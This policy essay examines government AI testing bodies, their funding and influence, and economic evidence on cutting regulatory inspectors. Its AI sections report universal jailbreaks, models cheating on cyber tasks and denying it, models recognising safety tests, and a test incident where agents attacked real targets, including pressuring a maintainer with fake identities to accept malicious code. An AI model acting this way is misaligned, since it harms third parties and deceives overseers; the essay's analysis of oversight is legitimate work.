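OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts of what happened in 2025, and both benefit from appearing to cooperate with governments. The governments' statements add almost no independent evidence. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST states that the companies made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work,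 but it is CAISI's parent body and has its own reasons to call the partnership a success.

The individual findings are still believable, because a company trying only to look good would be unlikely to disclose that outsiders could take over its product in half of their attempts. The accounts are good evidence that public testing has some effect. The size of that effect is much harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't rate the severity of the dozen or more reports, and neither company shows what share of all the faults it fixed governments found.

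Public testers may add little, because private testers also find faults. GPT-5.6 offers a useful comparison because OpenAI's private testing was unusually extensive. Four private organisations tested its safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that, before launch, it dealt with everything they found. The company also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The best attack from these searches succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards.

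Despite a very large private effort, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own testing, often within hours. It reported them to OpenAI, which worked to reproduce and block each one before general release. This is the best available evidence for public testing.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many universal jailbreaks the private testers found, or whether UK AISI found the same ones. UK AISI may also have tested earlier and weaker versions of the safeguards. Anthropic suggests that public bounty schemes, which pay anyone who reports a fault, could complement specialist teams, because the schemes bring in many varied reports while the teams can find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to spot. This supports using specialists, but not necessarily government ones, since some private firms employ specialists too.

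### False assurance

A government test could make a model seem safer than it is. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI could not verify the final version. Someone who heard that a government institute had tested GPT-5.5 could easily have assumed it had checked the safeguards OpenAI released.

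Similarly, Anthropic told customers in its announcement about Fable 5 that the US centre's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That month, the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so readers had only Anthropic's account of what the government testers thought.

Tests can also mislead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models UK AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so by itself it may lead to false alarms. The greater risk of false assurance comes from models that behave well because they recognise a test. When UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, the model showed signs of recognising the test in 3.2% of cases in one evaluation and 9% in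 another. The institute found no strong tendency to sabotage, but it urged caution about the result, partly because of these signs.

UK AISI has done a fair amount to avoid giving false assurance. It doesn't certify models as safe, and it expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had just blocked. OpenAI included this warning in the system card and released the model anyway. It reasoned that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, so the practical aim is to make them slow and expensive to find. Still, far fewer people will read a warning deep in a long technical document than will hear that a government has tested the model.

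The objection bears most strongly on developers' safety practice if government testing leads a company to do less of its own. OpenAI claims that it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, which would mean that government testing had not replaced the company's own. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, complains that evaluators cannot verify the final product and that developers are free to ignore them, but he doesn't want public testing to stop. His complaint is an argument for giving evaluators more power.

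### When the test itself causes harm

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AI agents there were supposed to break into a simulated computer network, but some had begun acting against real people and organisations on the internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, all by two of the models.

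| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online identities to pressure a real maintainer to approve it. A maintainer caught the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence that harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

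Several of the causes lay in the institute's test setup. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also broke the rules when their instructions were sound. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the institute had no live monitoring that could have caught them sooner.

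Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. UK AISI had also had a warning from an earlier test, which OpenAI mentions in the GPT-5.6 system card it published on 9 July. In that test, the model faced an impossible task, ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

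UK AISI defends itself by saying it exists to discover this kind of behaviour. That is partly persuasive, because developers need to know that their models can act this way. But the institute could have looked for the behaviour without exposing strangers to it, and in effect it admits this by changing its procedures. It is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. It also planned an independent review by METR.

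Moving dangerous tests from public to private bodies would not remove this risk. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident at Irregular, a private security firm that tests its models. A configuration error had connected a test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target.

In the same post, OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, the handling of login details, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI also wanted clearer rules for reporting incidents. UK AISI had told the company about the July incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. OpenAI did not say in the post what the new terms would be.

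### Access that developers can refuse

Anthropic had widened the US government's access a few weeks before the British incident. When the export controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, the company promised American evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised computing power and technical staff to work alongside the evaluators.

UK AISI's access, by contrast, seems to have shrunk. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The July incident may explain the change, but the timing alone does not establish that.

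Three other developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, kept releasing models for almost two years without an agreement with the US centre, although Google DeepMind and Microsoft had promised UK AISI early access.

Voluntary access also makes the record of public testing look better than it should, because the successes all involve models that developers chose to submit. If a company withholds a model because it is in a hurry or expects bad results, the record will leave out some of the models that most needed testing. If the September reports were right, the two companies withholding their models had both described the benefits of public testing in detail a year earlier.

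## Whether an evaluator's influence depends on money or on authority

UK AISI and the US centre test models from the same companies, and neither can compel a company to do anything. UK AISI has several times as much money. If influence over developers depends on money, UK AISI should have more influence, and the public record suggests that it does. But UK AISI is also closer to decision-makers in its government, so a simple comparison of the two bodies can't show which advantage matters more.

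### Budgets and staff

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to computing power. The British government's 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last a little over three and a half years.

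For fiscal 2026, Congress allowed the US centre up to $10 million, and the first half of its loan brought the total to about $15 million. The centre does not seem to publish a headcount. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, which would put the US centre at around 30 people if the comparison covers only technical staff.

Press reports give different sizes for the gap because they use different American figures. £66 million is about $88 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

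| American figure | Amount | British budget as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15m | 5.9 |
| Appropriation alone | $10m | 8.8 |

In July 2026, Transformer included the loan in the American budget and put the British budget at "almost six times" as much. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* counted only the $10 million and called it about one-eighth of the British budget. (It is nearer one-ninth by the table's figures, so AP probably rounded or used a slightly different British figure.) The apparent increase from six times to eight therefore doesn't reflect an American cut.

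The $15 million figure is the better guide to what the centre could do in 2026, while the $10 million figure better shows what Congress has been willing to fund. Neither body spends all its money on testing developers' models. UK AISI also develops ways to reduce the risks it finds, and the centre has many other tasks.

The funding gap is about to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October, but did not say how many years it would cover. If the government spread it over three years on top of the existing £66 million a year, the institute would have £106 million a year, about fourteen times the centre's appropriation.

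The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre with secure computing facilities, which it estimates would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The federation is arguing for expansion, so its estimate may be high. Still, the British budget falls towards the lower end of the annual range, while the existing centre's $15 million is less than a quarter of the minimum.

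### What each body has produced

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time its parent department, DSIT (2026), published its annual report in July. That autumn, AISI released an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and an account of how the institute was securing its own tests after the July incident. It also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a long test.

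The US centre's public output stopped in June. That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House to ask that the centre be free to publish again as far as possible. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) singles out for praise the centre's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dated September 2025 and May 2026. These evaluations usefully warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models, but they put little pressure on American developers to improve their own. The halt may therefore have reduced public pressure on those developers less than it first appears, because some of the centre's most prominent reports were about Chinese models.

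Counting publications also misses the private reports that prompt developers to fix faults. Developers' system cards partly make up for this, since they sometimes name the outside body that found a fault.

### Why the system cards named only British findings

Transformer compared two system cards from the summer of 2026 and found that both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that the US centre had. The table shows these cards alongside OpenAI's account of its work with both bodies the year before.

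| Developer's document | Faults credited to UK AISI | Faults credited to the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post on joint testing, September 2025 | Weaknesses in biological safeguards, in more than a dozen reports | Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent |
| Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Several | None |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Several, including universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse | None |

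This is a small sample, with two companies, two system cards from a single summer and nothing from Google. A blog post about working with governments is also more likely to credit both bodies than a system card is. Even so, the contrast between the bodies needs an explanation.

Staffing could explain the lack of American findings almost by itself. Suppose that the two cards listed six British findings, and that the US centre had a third of the staff and found faults at the same rate per person. We would then expect two American findings. If faults turn up independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 14%, which is low but not very surprising. The centre's staff also had to evaluate foreign models, so the true chance may have been higher.

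Staffing doesn't explain the change since 2025 so easily. The centre's appropriation was the same in 2025 and 2026, and the loan gave it more to spend in the second year. It may have lost skilled people in the meantime, but nobody has published how many.

The centre's test results may have come too late for the Mythos and Fable card. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its card three days before it had to suspend the model, and according to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before the suspension. Timing is a weaker explanation for GPT-5.6, which the centre tested during the limited release, before OpenAI published the card.

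The American findings may also exist but be classified. Budd explains that under the executive order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the government's classified cyber assessments with developers. A developer could hardly publish such a result in a system card. But Anthropic published its card only a week after the order, when the new process can barely have started. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not explain why findings about biological weapons are missing.

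The halt to the centre's publications is a weaker explanation than it seems, because it applied to the centre's own assessments and not to system cards, which companies publish themselves. Anthropic publicly quoted the centre's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards after the halt had begun, so companies could evidently still mention the centre's work in some form. Officials might have tolerated praise but objected to a list of faults, or Anthropic might have preferred to quote the praise.

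Political distrust is the hardest explanation to test. The White House was hostile to Anthropic, which might have led the company to share less with a government office. At the end of June, however, Anthropic promised American evaluators earlier access. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration and wanted the centre to have more money, yet its card listed no American findings either. If distrust had been the main cause, the two cards should have differed.

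The most likely explanation is that a small staff found less, with bad timing also contributing in Anthropic's case. This supports the premise that influence depends on money, at least for influence that comes from finding faults. The support is moderate because one American finding in either card would have weakened it considerably.

### The centre's part in the restrictions on Anthropic's models

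The best evidence for the opposing view, that authority matters more than money, is the decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The US centre seems to have tested the model before the restrictions, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The centre was also part of the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision. Even so, according to Transformer, the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

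The outcome depended on people with access to the president. Transformer describes a contest among a group that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the president's chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the government's first response, and none came from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

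More money would probably not have put Fall among the seven. It might have bought a faster or more thorough test, but the officials already had access to a test and apparently gave it little weight. Transformer says the centre also played only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6, even though it tested that model too.

The dispute over Mythos and Fable shows how little influence the centre had on its own government, but it is weaker evidence about the centre's influence on developers, which is what the premise concerns. The two are connected, because a developer has more reason to listen to testers who can get a release stopped. But a developer can also fix a fault because it is embarrassing or dangerous, whatever the White House thinks of the people who found it. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, when the centre was no more powerful than during the dispute.

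Authority without good testing can lead to poor decisions. The government acted on a report by Amazon's researchers about a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic had an interest in calling it minor, but if it was right, officials might have chosen a narrower restriction had they listened more closely to their own testers. In that case, the centre's expertise would have been most valuable as advice to those officials, but the centre could not make them follow it.

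### Why UK AISI's advantages are hard to separate

UK AISI also lacks legal powers, so its influence cannot come from formal authority, but it is well connected. According to Transformer, the institute contributes to regulators' work, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director.

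The AI Security Institute's government connections have survived a change of prime minister. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, as an adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. By July, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer and decided to disband the department that housed the institute. Computer Weekly reports that members of the House of Lords asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, thought a new department would take twelve months to get going, or about three generations of advanced models. Two months later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The extra £120 million followed in October.

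UK AISI kept both its budget and its connections through an upheaval that could have damaged either, which makes it harder to tell their effects apart. Money and connections also reinforce each other, because a well-funded body can hire people whom a prime minister wants as advisers, and having such an adviser on staff leaves it better placed to ask for money.

In a Lords debate in June, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government's spokesperson said the institute had early access because it was "very well respected by developers". That respect presumably depends on skilled staff, and so partly on money. But by September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly withholding new models from the institute, even though its budget had not fallen. The July incident may have reduced their respect for it, or the companies may have had other reasons.

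The US centre, by contrast, gained access, going from agreements with two developers to agreements with five while its appropriation stayed flat. Budgets therefore seem to be a poor guide to access over a year or two. An evaluator needs some minimum of competence before developers will work with it, and the US centre apparently still had enough at $10 million to $15 million a year. Beyond that minimum, companies seem to respond more to what a government might do next and to whether they trust the testers with their models.

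Funding an evaluator also doesn't oblige developers to act on its warnings. In a Commons debate in May 2026, transcribed by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. She raised the idea of mandatory vetting before release. Just before she spoke, the minister had said that regulations already applied to AI where people use it, and that the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the law on illegal content. The institute may not have found the fault in Grok, since tests for help with cyber-attacks or weapons could easily miss it. But even if it had, xAI would have been free to release the model.

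The evidence partly supports the premise that funding cuts affect industry safety practice. A cut would probably reduce the number of faults an evaluator finds, and so the number developers fix as a result. The effect on the evaluator's access is much less certain. A cut would have made little difference to the decisions about Mythos and Fable, because the centre already had little influence over them.

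### Two bills to strengthen the US centre

Members of Congress have proposed remedies for both weaknesses. The centre has no statute of its own, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could remake it with an announcement in 2025, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Republican representative Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and modestly increase its funding. Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan have also drafted the Great American AI Act, which would go much further.

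| | US centre in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10m, plus $5m from a loan | Up to $20m a year, 2027 to 2032 | Up to $100m |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department's decision | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Inside NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Powers | Voluntary agreements only | No new ones, but a study of whether to add some | Licensing of the auditors that developers must use |
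| Progress by July 2026 | Already operating | Approved by a House committee | Not yet introduced |

Both bills authorise spending but don't provide the money, which appropriators would still have to find each year. At $20 million, the centre would have less than a quarter of UK AISI's current budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that the centre could then do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

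The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call reports that Obernolte thought $20 million "insufficient" for all the centre's duties. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. Transformer adds that a House rule barred the bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriators, which was then $20 million.

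A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a secure job. It would not by itself make officials listen to the centre, and the White House could presumably still choose its director. The proposed study might matter more in the long run. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War. They reason in part that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

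The draft Great American AI Act would give the centre a role closer to a regulator's, by having it license and oversee private organisations that audit developers' models. The largest developers would have to use a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. Requiring audits would address the problem of access more directly than a larger budget would.

The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that most Democrats found this provision too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately, and the section on auditors could return after the November elections. The AI Security and Innovation Act had better prospects, but after the committee approved it, it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it has not passed when this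 Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

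## What regulated firms did when inspectors were cut

Economists studying banks, factories and polluters have generally found that firms take less care when fewer inspectors are watching. However, those inspectors could punish firms themselves or were backed by an authority that could.

### The deterrence model

Economists usually explain such findings with a model of deterrence, in which a firm weighs the cost of a precaution against the penalty it can expect for going without:

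expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty

If the penalty for skipping a required precaution is $5 million and inspectors catch 10% of offenders, skipping it costs a firm $500,000 on average, so a precaution that costs $300,000 is worth buying. If a budget cut lowers the chance of detection to 2%, the expected penalty falls to $100,000, and the firm does better on average by breaking the law, even though neither the law nor the penalty has changed.

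This firm's decision changes when the chance of detection drops below 6% ($300,000 ÷ $5 million). A cut that lowers the chance from 10% to 7% would make no difference to it, but a further drop to 5% would. Across an industry the effect is more gradual, because precautions cost some firms more than others. When the chance falls from 10% to 2%, the firms that drop the precaution are those for which it costs between $100,000 and $500,000. Firms with lower costs keep it, and firms with higher costs never took it.

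A legislature could make up for the lost inspectors by raising the penalty. At a 2% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $15 million to make the $300,000 precaution worthwhile again, and a small firm might go bankrupt before it paid that much.

The model leaves out a firm's other reasons to be careful. If the precaution also prevents accidents that would cost the firm $250,000 on average, it is worth a total of $350,000 to the firm after the cut, and the firm keeps it. The model also includes only the threat that inspectors pose. Inspectors may also point out hazards that managers missed and would gladly fix, which matters a good deal when the inspectors have no power to punish.

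### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

The best evidence comes from American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which take deposits and traditionally lend the money to home buyers. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 its headquarters moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of the supervision staff resigned rather than go. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) uses the move as a natural experiment.

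The supervisory office's move from Arkansas to Dallas is a useful case because the reasons for it were unrelated to the condition of the thrifts. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked the move until their influence waned. The official reason was that Dallas had better air connections. The move followed within months of its approval and the relocation packages were meagre, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division left, including its chief. Nine of the eleven who stayed were clerical and administrative staff. The other two were field agents, who had to cover nearly 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts.

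The bank had not intended any of this. Before the move, its president had warned that supervision needed skills that were "not routinely available in any job market". The examiners, a separate staff who checked the thrifts' books, did not leave in such numbers, but the disruption sharply reduced their examinations. These did not return to the old level until 1986. Recruitment was slow, partly because the Reagan administration was trying to shrink the government. In 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the share in the system as a whole.

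To measure how the thrifts responded, Kandrac and Schlusche added up three kinds of investment that were riskier than home loans: loans on commercial property, loans to buy and develop land, and stakes in service corporations (subsidiaries through which thrifts could make other investments). They tracked the total as a share of assets from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They included only thrifts with a federal charter because these faced nearly identical rules in every district.

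The share of risky investments followed parallel paths in the ninth district and elsewhere before the move, then rose sharply in the ninth district while staying almost flat in the others. On average over the period after the move, it rose about 5 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, or 3.5 points more after adjusting for the local economy and each thrift's condition. The ninth district's thrifts started with about 7.5% of their assets in these investments, so the loss of supervision increased the share by roughly half to two-thirds. The gap was still widening at the end of 1985, when it passed 7 points.

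This was dangerous because thrifts had little capital to absorb losses. By the mid-1980s their tangible net worth averaged less than 1% of assets. A thrift that put an extra 5% of its assets into risky loans and lost a fifth of that money would have lost 1% of its assets and become insolvent.

The obvious rival explanation is that Texas and Louisiana had been through an oil boom, which encouraged speculation in land. Thrifts there might have invested heavily in property whoever supervised them. The table shows how Kandrac and Schlusche (2019), in conference slides on the same study, tested this. The first row comes from the 2017 paper.

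| Comparison | Extra rise in risky investments, unadjusted | After adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-district thrifts and thrifts in all other districts | about 5 points | about 3.5 points |
| Thrifts in Arkansas and in neighbouring Missouri | 9.1 points | 4.7 to 5.0 points |
| Ninth-district thrifts and thrifts in other oil states | 3.0 points | 2.9 to 4.1 points |
| Commercial banks in the ninth district and elsewhere | no significant difference | no significant difference |

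Arkansas and Missouri are similar in size and neither depended on oil, but Arkansas had lost its supervisors and Missouri, in a different district, had not. Commercial banks are also a useful comparison because they worked in the same towns as the thrifts and could make the same risky loans, but had different supervisors, who had not moved. If the regional economy had caused the change, the commercial banks should have shown it too. Desperation doesn't seem to explain the risk-taking either, because thrifts with plenty of capital responded as strongly as thrifts with little.

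At the start of 1986, the chairman of the national board that oversaw the system borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from ten other districts for six weeks. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) reports that they carried out more than three times as many examinations in those weeks as the district had in all of 1985. The extra risk-taking then stopped, as the deterrence model would predict. This is weaker evidence for the model than the original rise in risk-taking, because falling property values in the oil states in the later 1980s would have discouraged new lending anyway.

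Between 1983 and 1990, resolving a failed thrift cost an average of 80.7% of its assets in the Dallas district, compared with 35.7% in the next most expensive district. Among commercial banks, the same region ranked only seventh of twelve. After adjustments, the cost of a thrift failure as a share of assets was still about 30 percentage points higher in the Dallas district than elsewhere. In a later version of the study, cited by Bank Director, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the missing supervision led to about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

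These costs exaggerate how much the thrifts themselves changed, because the short-staffed supervisors were slow to close insolvent thrifts and losses grew in the meantime. Failed thrifts in the ninth district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche attribute the higher cost of each failure to these delays and to the larger amount of bad assets the insurance fund took on. The estimate of additional failures requires more assumptions than the estimate of risky lending. Too few thrifts had failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison, so the 2017 paper relied on evidence from other districts that the same kinds of loan made failure more likely.

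Dallas is the most dramatic case, but other banking research supports the main result. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studied a bank regulator that closed some of its field offices. The banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that stricter supervision during the 2008 financial crisis made troubled banks admit more losses and pay smaller dividends. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a literature review, reports that studies generally find that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking.

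### A supervisor that closed and left its banks under stricter ones

Congress abolished the national thrift board in 1989 and replaced it with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS closed in July 2011 because many people blamed its leniency for the failures of Washington Mutual and other large lenders in the financial crisis. If closing a public body always weakened oversight, the thrifts the OTS had supervised should have become less careful, as those in the ninth district had.

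*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) examines institutions that became more careful after the Dodd-Frank Act transferred the Office of Thrift Supervision's powers to two stricter bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The change affected about 10% of American deposit-taking institutions, whatever their financial condition. The paper compares them with commercial banks that kept the same supervisor.

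After the transfer, the former OTS banks were more likely to recognise losses on bad loans. Their formal agreements with the new supervisors more often required better ways of rating risk, closer monitoring of collateral, and sometimes a review of whether senior managers were qualified. More directors and executives left. The banks' lending to small businesses rose by about 10% relative to other banks in the same county and year. The rise came from well-capitalised banks, while those with below-average capital lent less. Granja and Leuz found no sign that the additional lending was riskier, and they attribute the increase to better management.

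The study had no data on individual borrowers, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that supervision became stricter. The years after a mortgage crisis are also a difficult time to study lenders that specialised in mortgages, although the comparisons within counties deal with much of that problem.

In Dallas, the agency and its rules survived but the supervisors left. When the OTS closed in 2011, experienced supervisors with full legal powers took over its banks on a fixed date. The formal closure of a testing body is therefore a poor guide to the harm that follows. It matters more whether a successor has the staff and authority to do the work from the start.

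### Cleaner air on the days with a monitor

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides a different kind of test, because anyone can find out in advance when many of the monitoring sites will be off. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses these sites to check whether counties meet national limits under the Clean Air Act on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and dust. To save money, many sites take a sample only once every six days, and the EPA publishes the calendar a year ahead. In 1993 the agency estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling. With roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule, the saving was about $12 million a year.

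*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on days when ground monitors were on and days when they were off. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. Weather is unlikely to be the cause, because no natural process follows the monitors' six-day cycle. The gap also disappeared after a monitor was retired, and it did not appear at sites that sampled every day.

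The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit and almost zero when its air had recently been good. Deterrence would produce this pattern, since a bad reading matters most to a county that is about to break the limit. A county that does so faces tougher rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects.

Because the penalties fall on whole counties, local governments also have reasons to manage the readings. Officials can issue air quality warnings, which ask residents and businesses to pollute less. Zou found that officials across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue these warnings on monitored days. Large gaps were also more common where wood product manufacturers were concentrated. These plants pollute heavily but often run below full capacity, which probably makes it easier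 for them to cut back for a day.

Some local agencies may go further and shut down monitors deliberately. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas.

Zou's study measures only changes that a polluter can make from one day to the next. A factory won't remove an installed filter for a single day, so the gap is weak evidence of what would happen if monitoring stopped for good. Over several years, polluters might put off replacing equipment, and the effect could be much larger. The effect could also be small if firms had other reasons to keep the equipment.

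### The pause in environmental enforcement in 2020

On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for breaches of routine monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, training and reporting requirements if it agreed that the COVID-19 pandemic had caused them. Its emissions limits formally stayed in place, but a plant that stops measuring its emissions is harder to catch when it exceeds the limits. In the model, the announcement therefore removed the penalty for failing to report and lowered the chance of detecting pollution.

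Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared counties with many sites on the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of facilities that release toxic chemicals, with counties that had fewer. In their earlier draft, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (2020), each county in the first group had six or more sites, including at least one that polluted the air. After the announcement, pollution in counties with more sites rose by 11.8% compared with the rest.

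That is a large effect for a policy that left the emission limits in place, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The pandemic was changing traffic and industrial output in the same weeks, probably by different amounts in industrial counties than in others. Persico and Johnson adjusted for stay-at-home orders and, using mobile phone data, for how far people travelled. But the pollution equation in their 2020 draft did not adjust for the weather, which can change fine particle levels considerably from day to day. The draft's data also covered only two months, from late February to late April.

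Persico and Johnson's estimates of the effect on health changed a lot between versions. In July 2020, they put the increase in COVID-19 cases at 38.8% and in deaths at 19.1%. The published figures are 53% and 10.6%. The change suggests that results from such a short and unusual period depend heavily on the method, though it doesn't directly undermine the pollution estimate.

The EPA rejected the criticism. E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy* reports that officials described the policy as relief from routine paperwork for industries disrupted by the pandemic, and said it had not made air quality worse. Persico and Johnson's result is reasonable evidence that firms respond when a regulator publicly promises not to punish them. It is weaker than the evidence from Dallas, which came from years of data with several good comparison groups and no pandemic.

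### Workplace inspections at random

Inspectors usually visit the firms that look most dangerous, which makes it hard to tell what their visits achieve. They are more likely to inspect a factory after an accident, but its injuries would probably fall even without an inspection, because the accident was unusual. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem by choosing some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random.

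*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26%. The study used data from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, which can make injuries seem to rise when only the records have improved.

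Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team had studied. Compensation costs averaged about $25,000 a year per firm, so a 26% reduction saved roughly $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. The team found no significant effect on employment, pay, sales or survival. The sales estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

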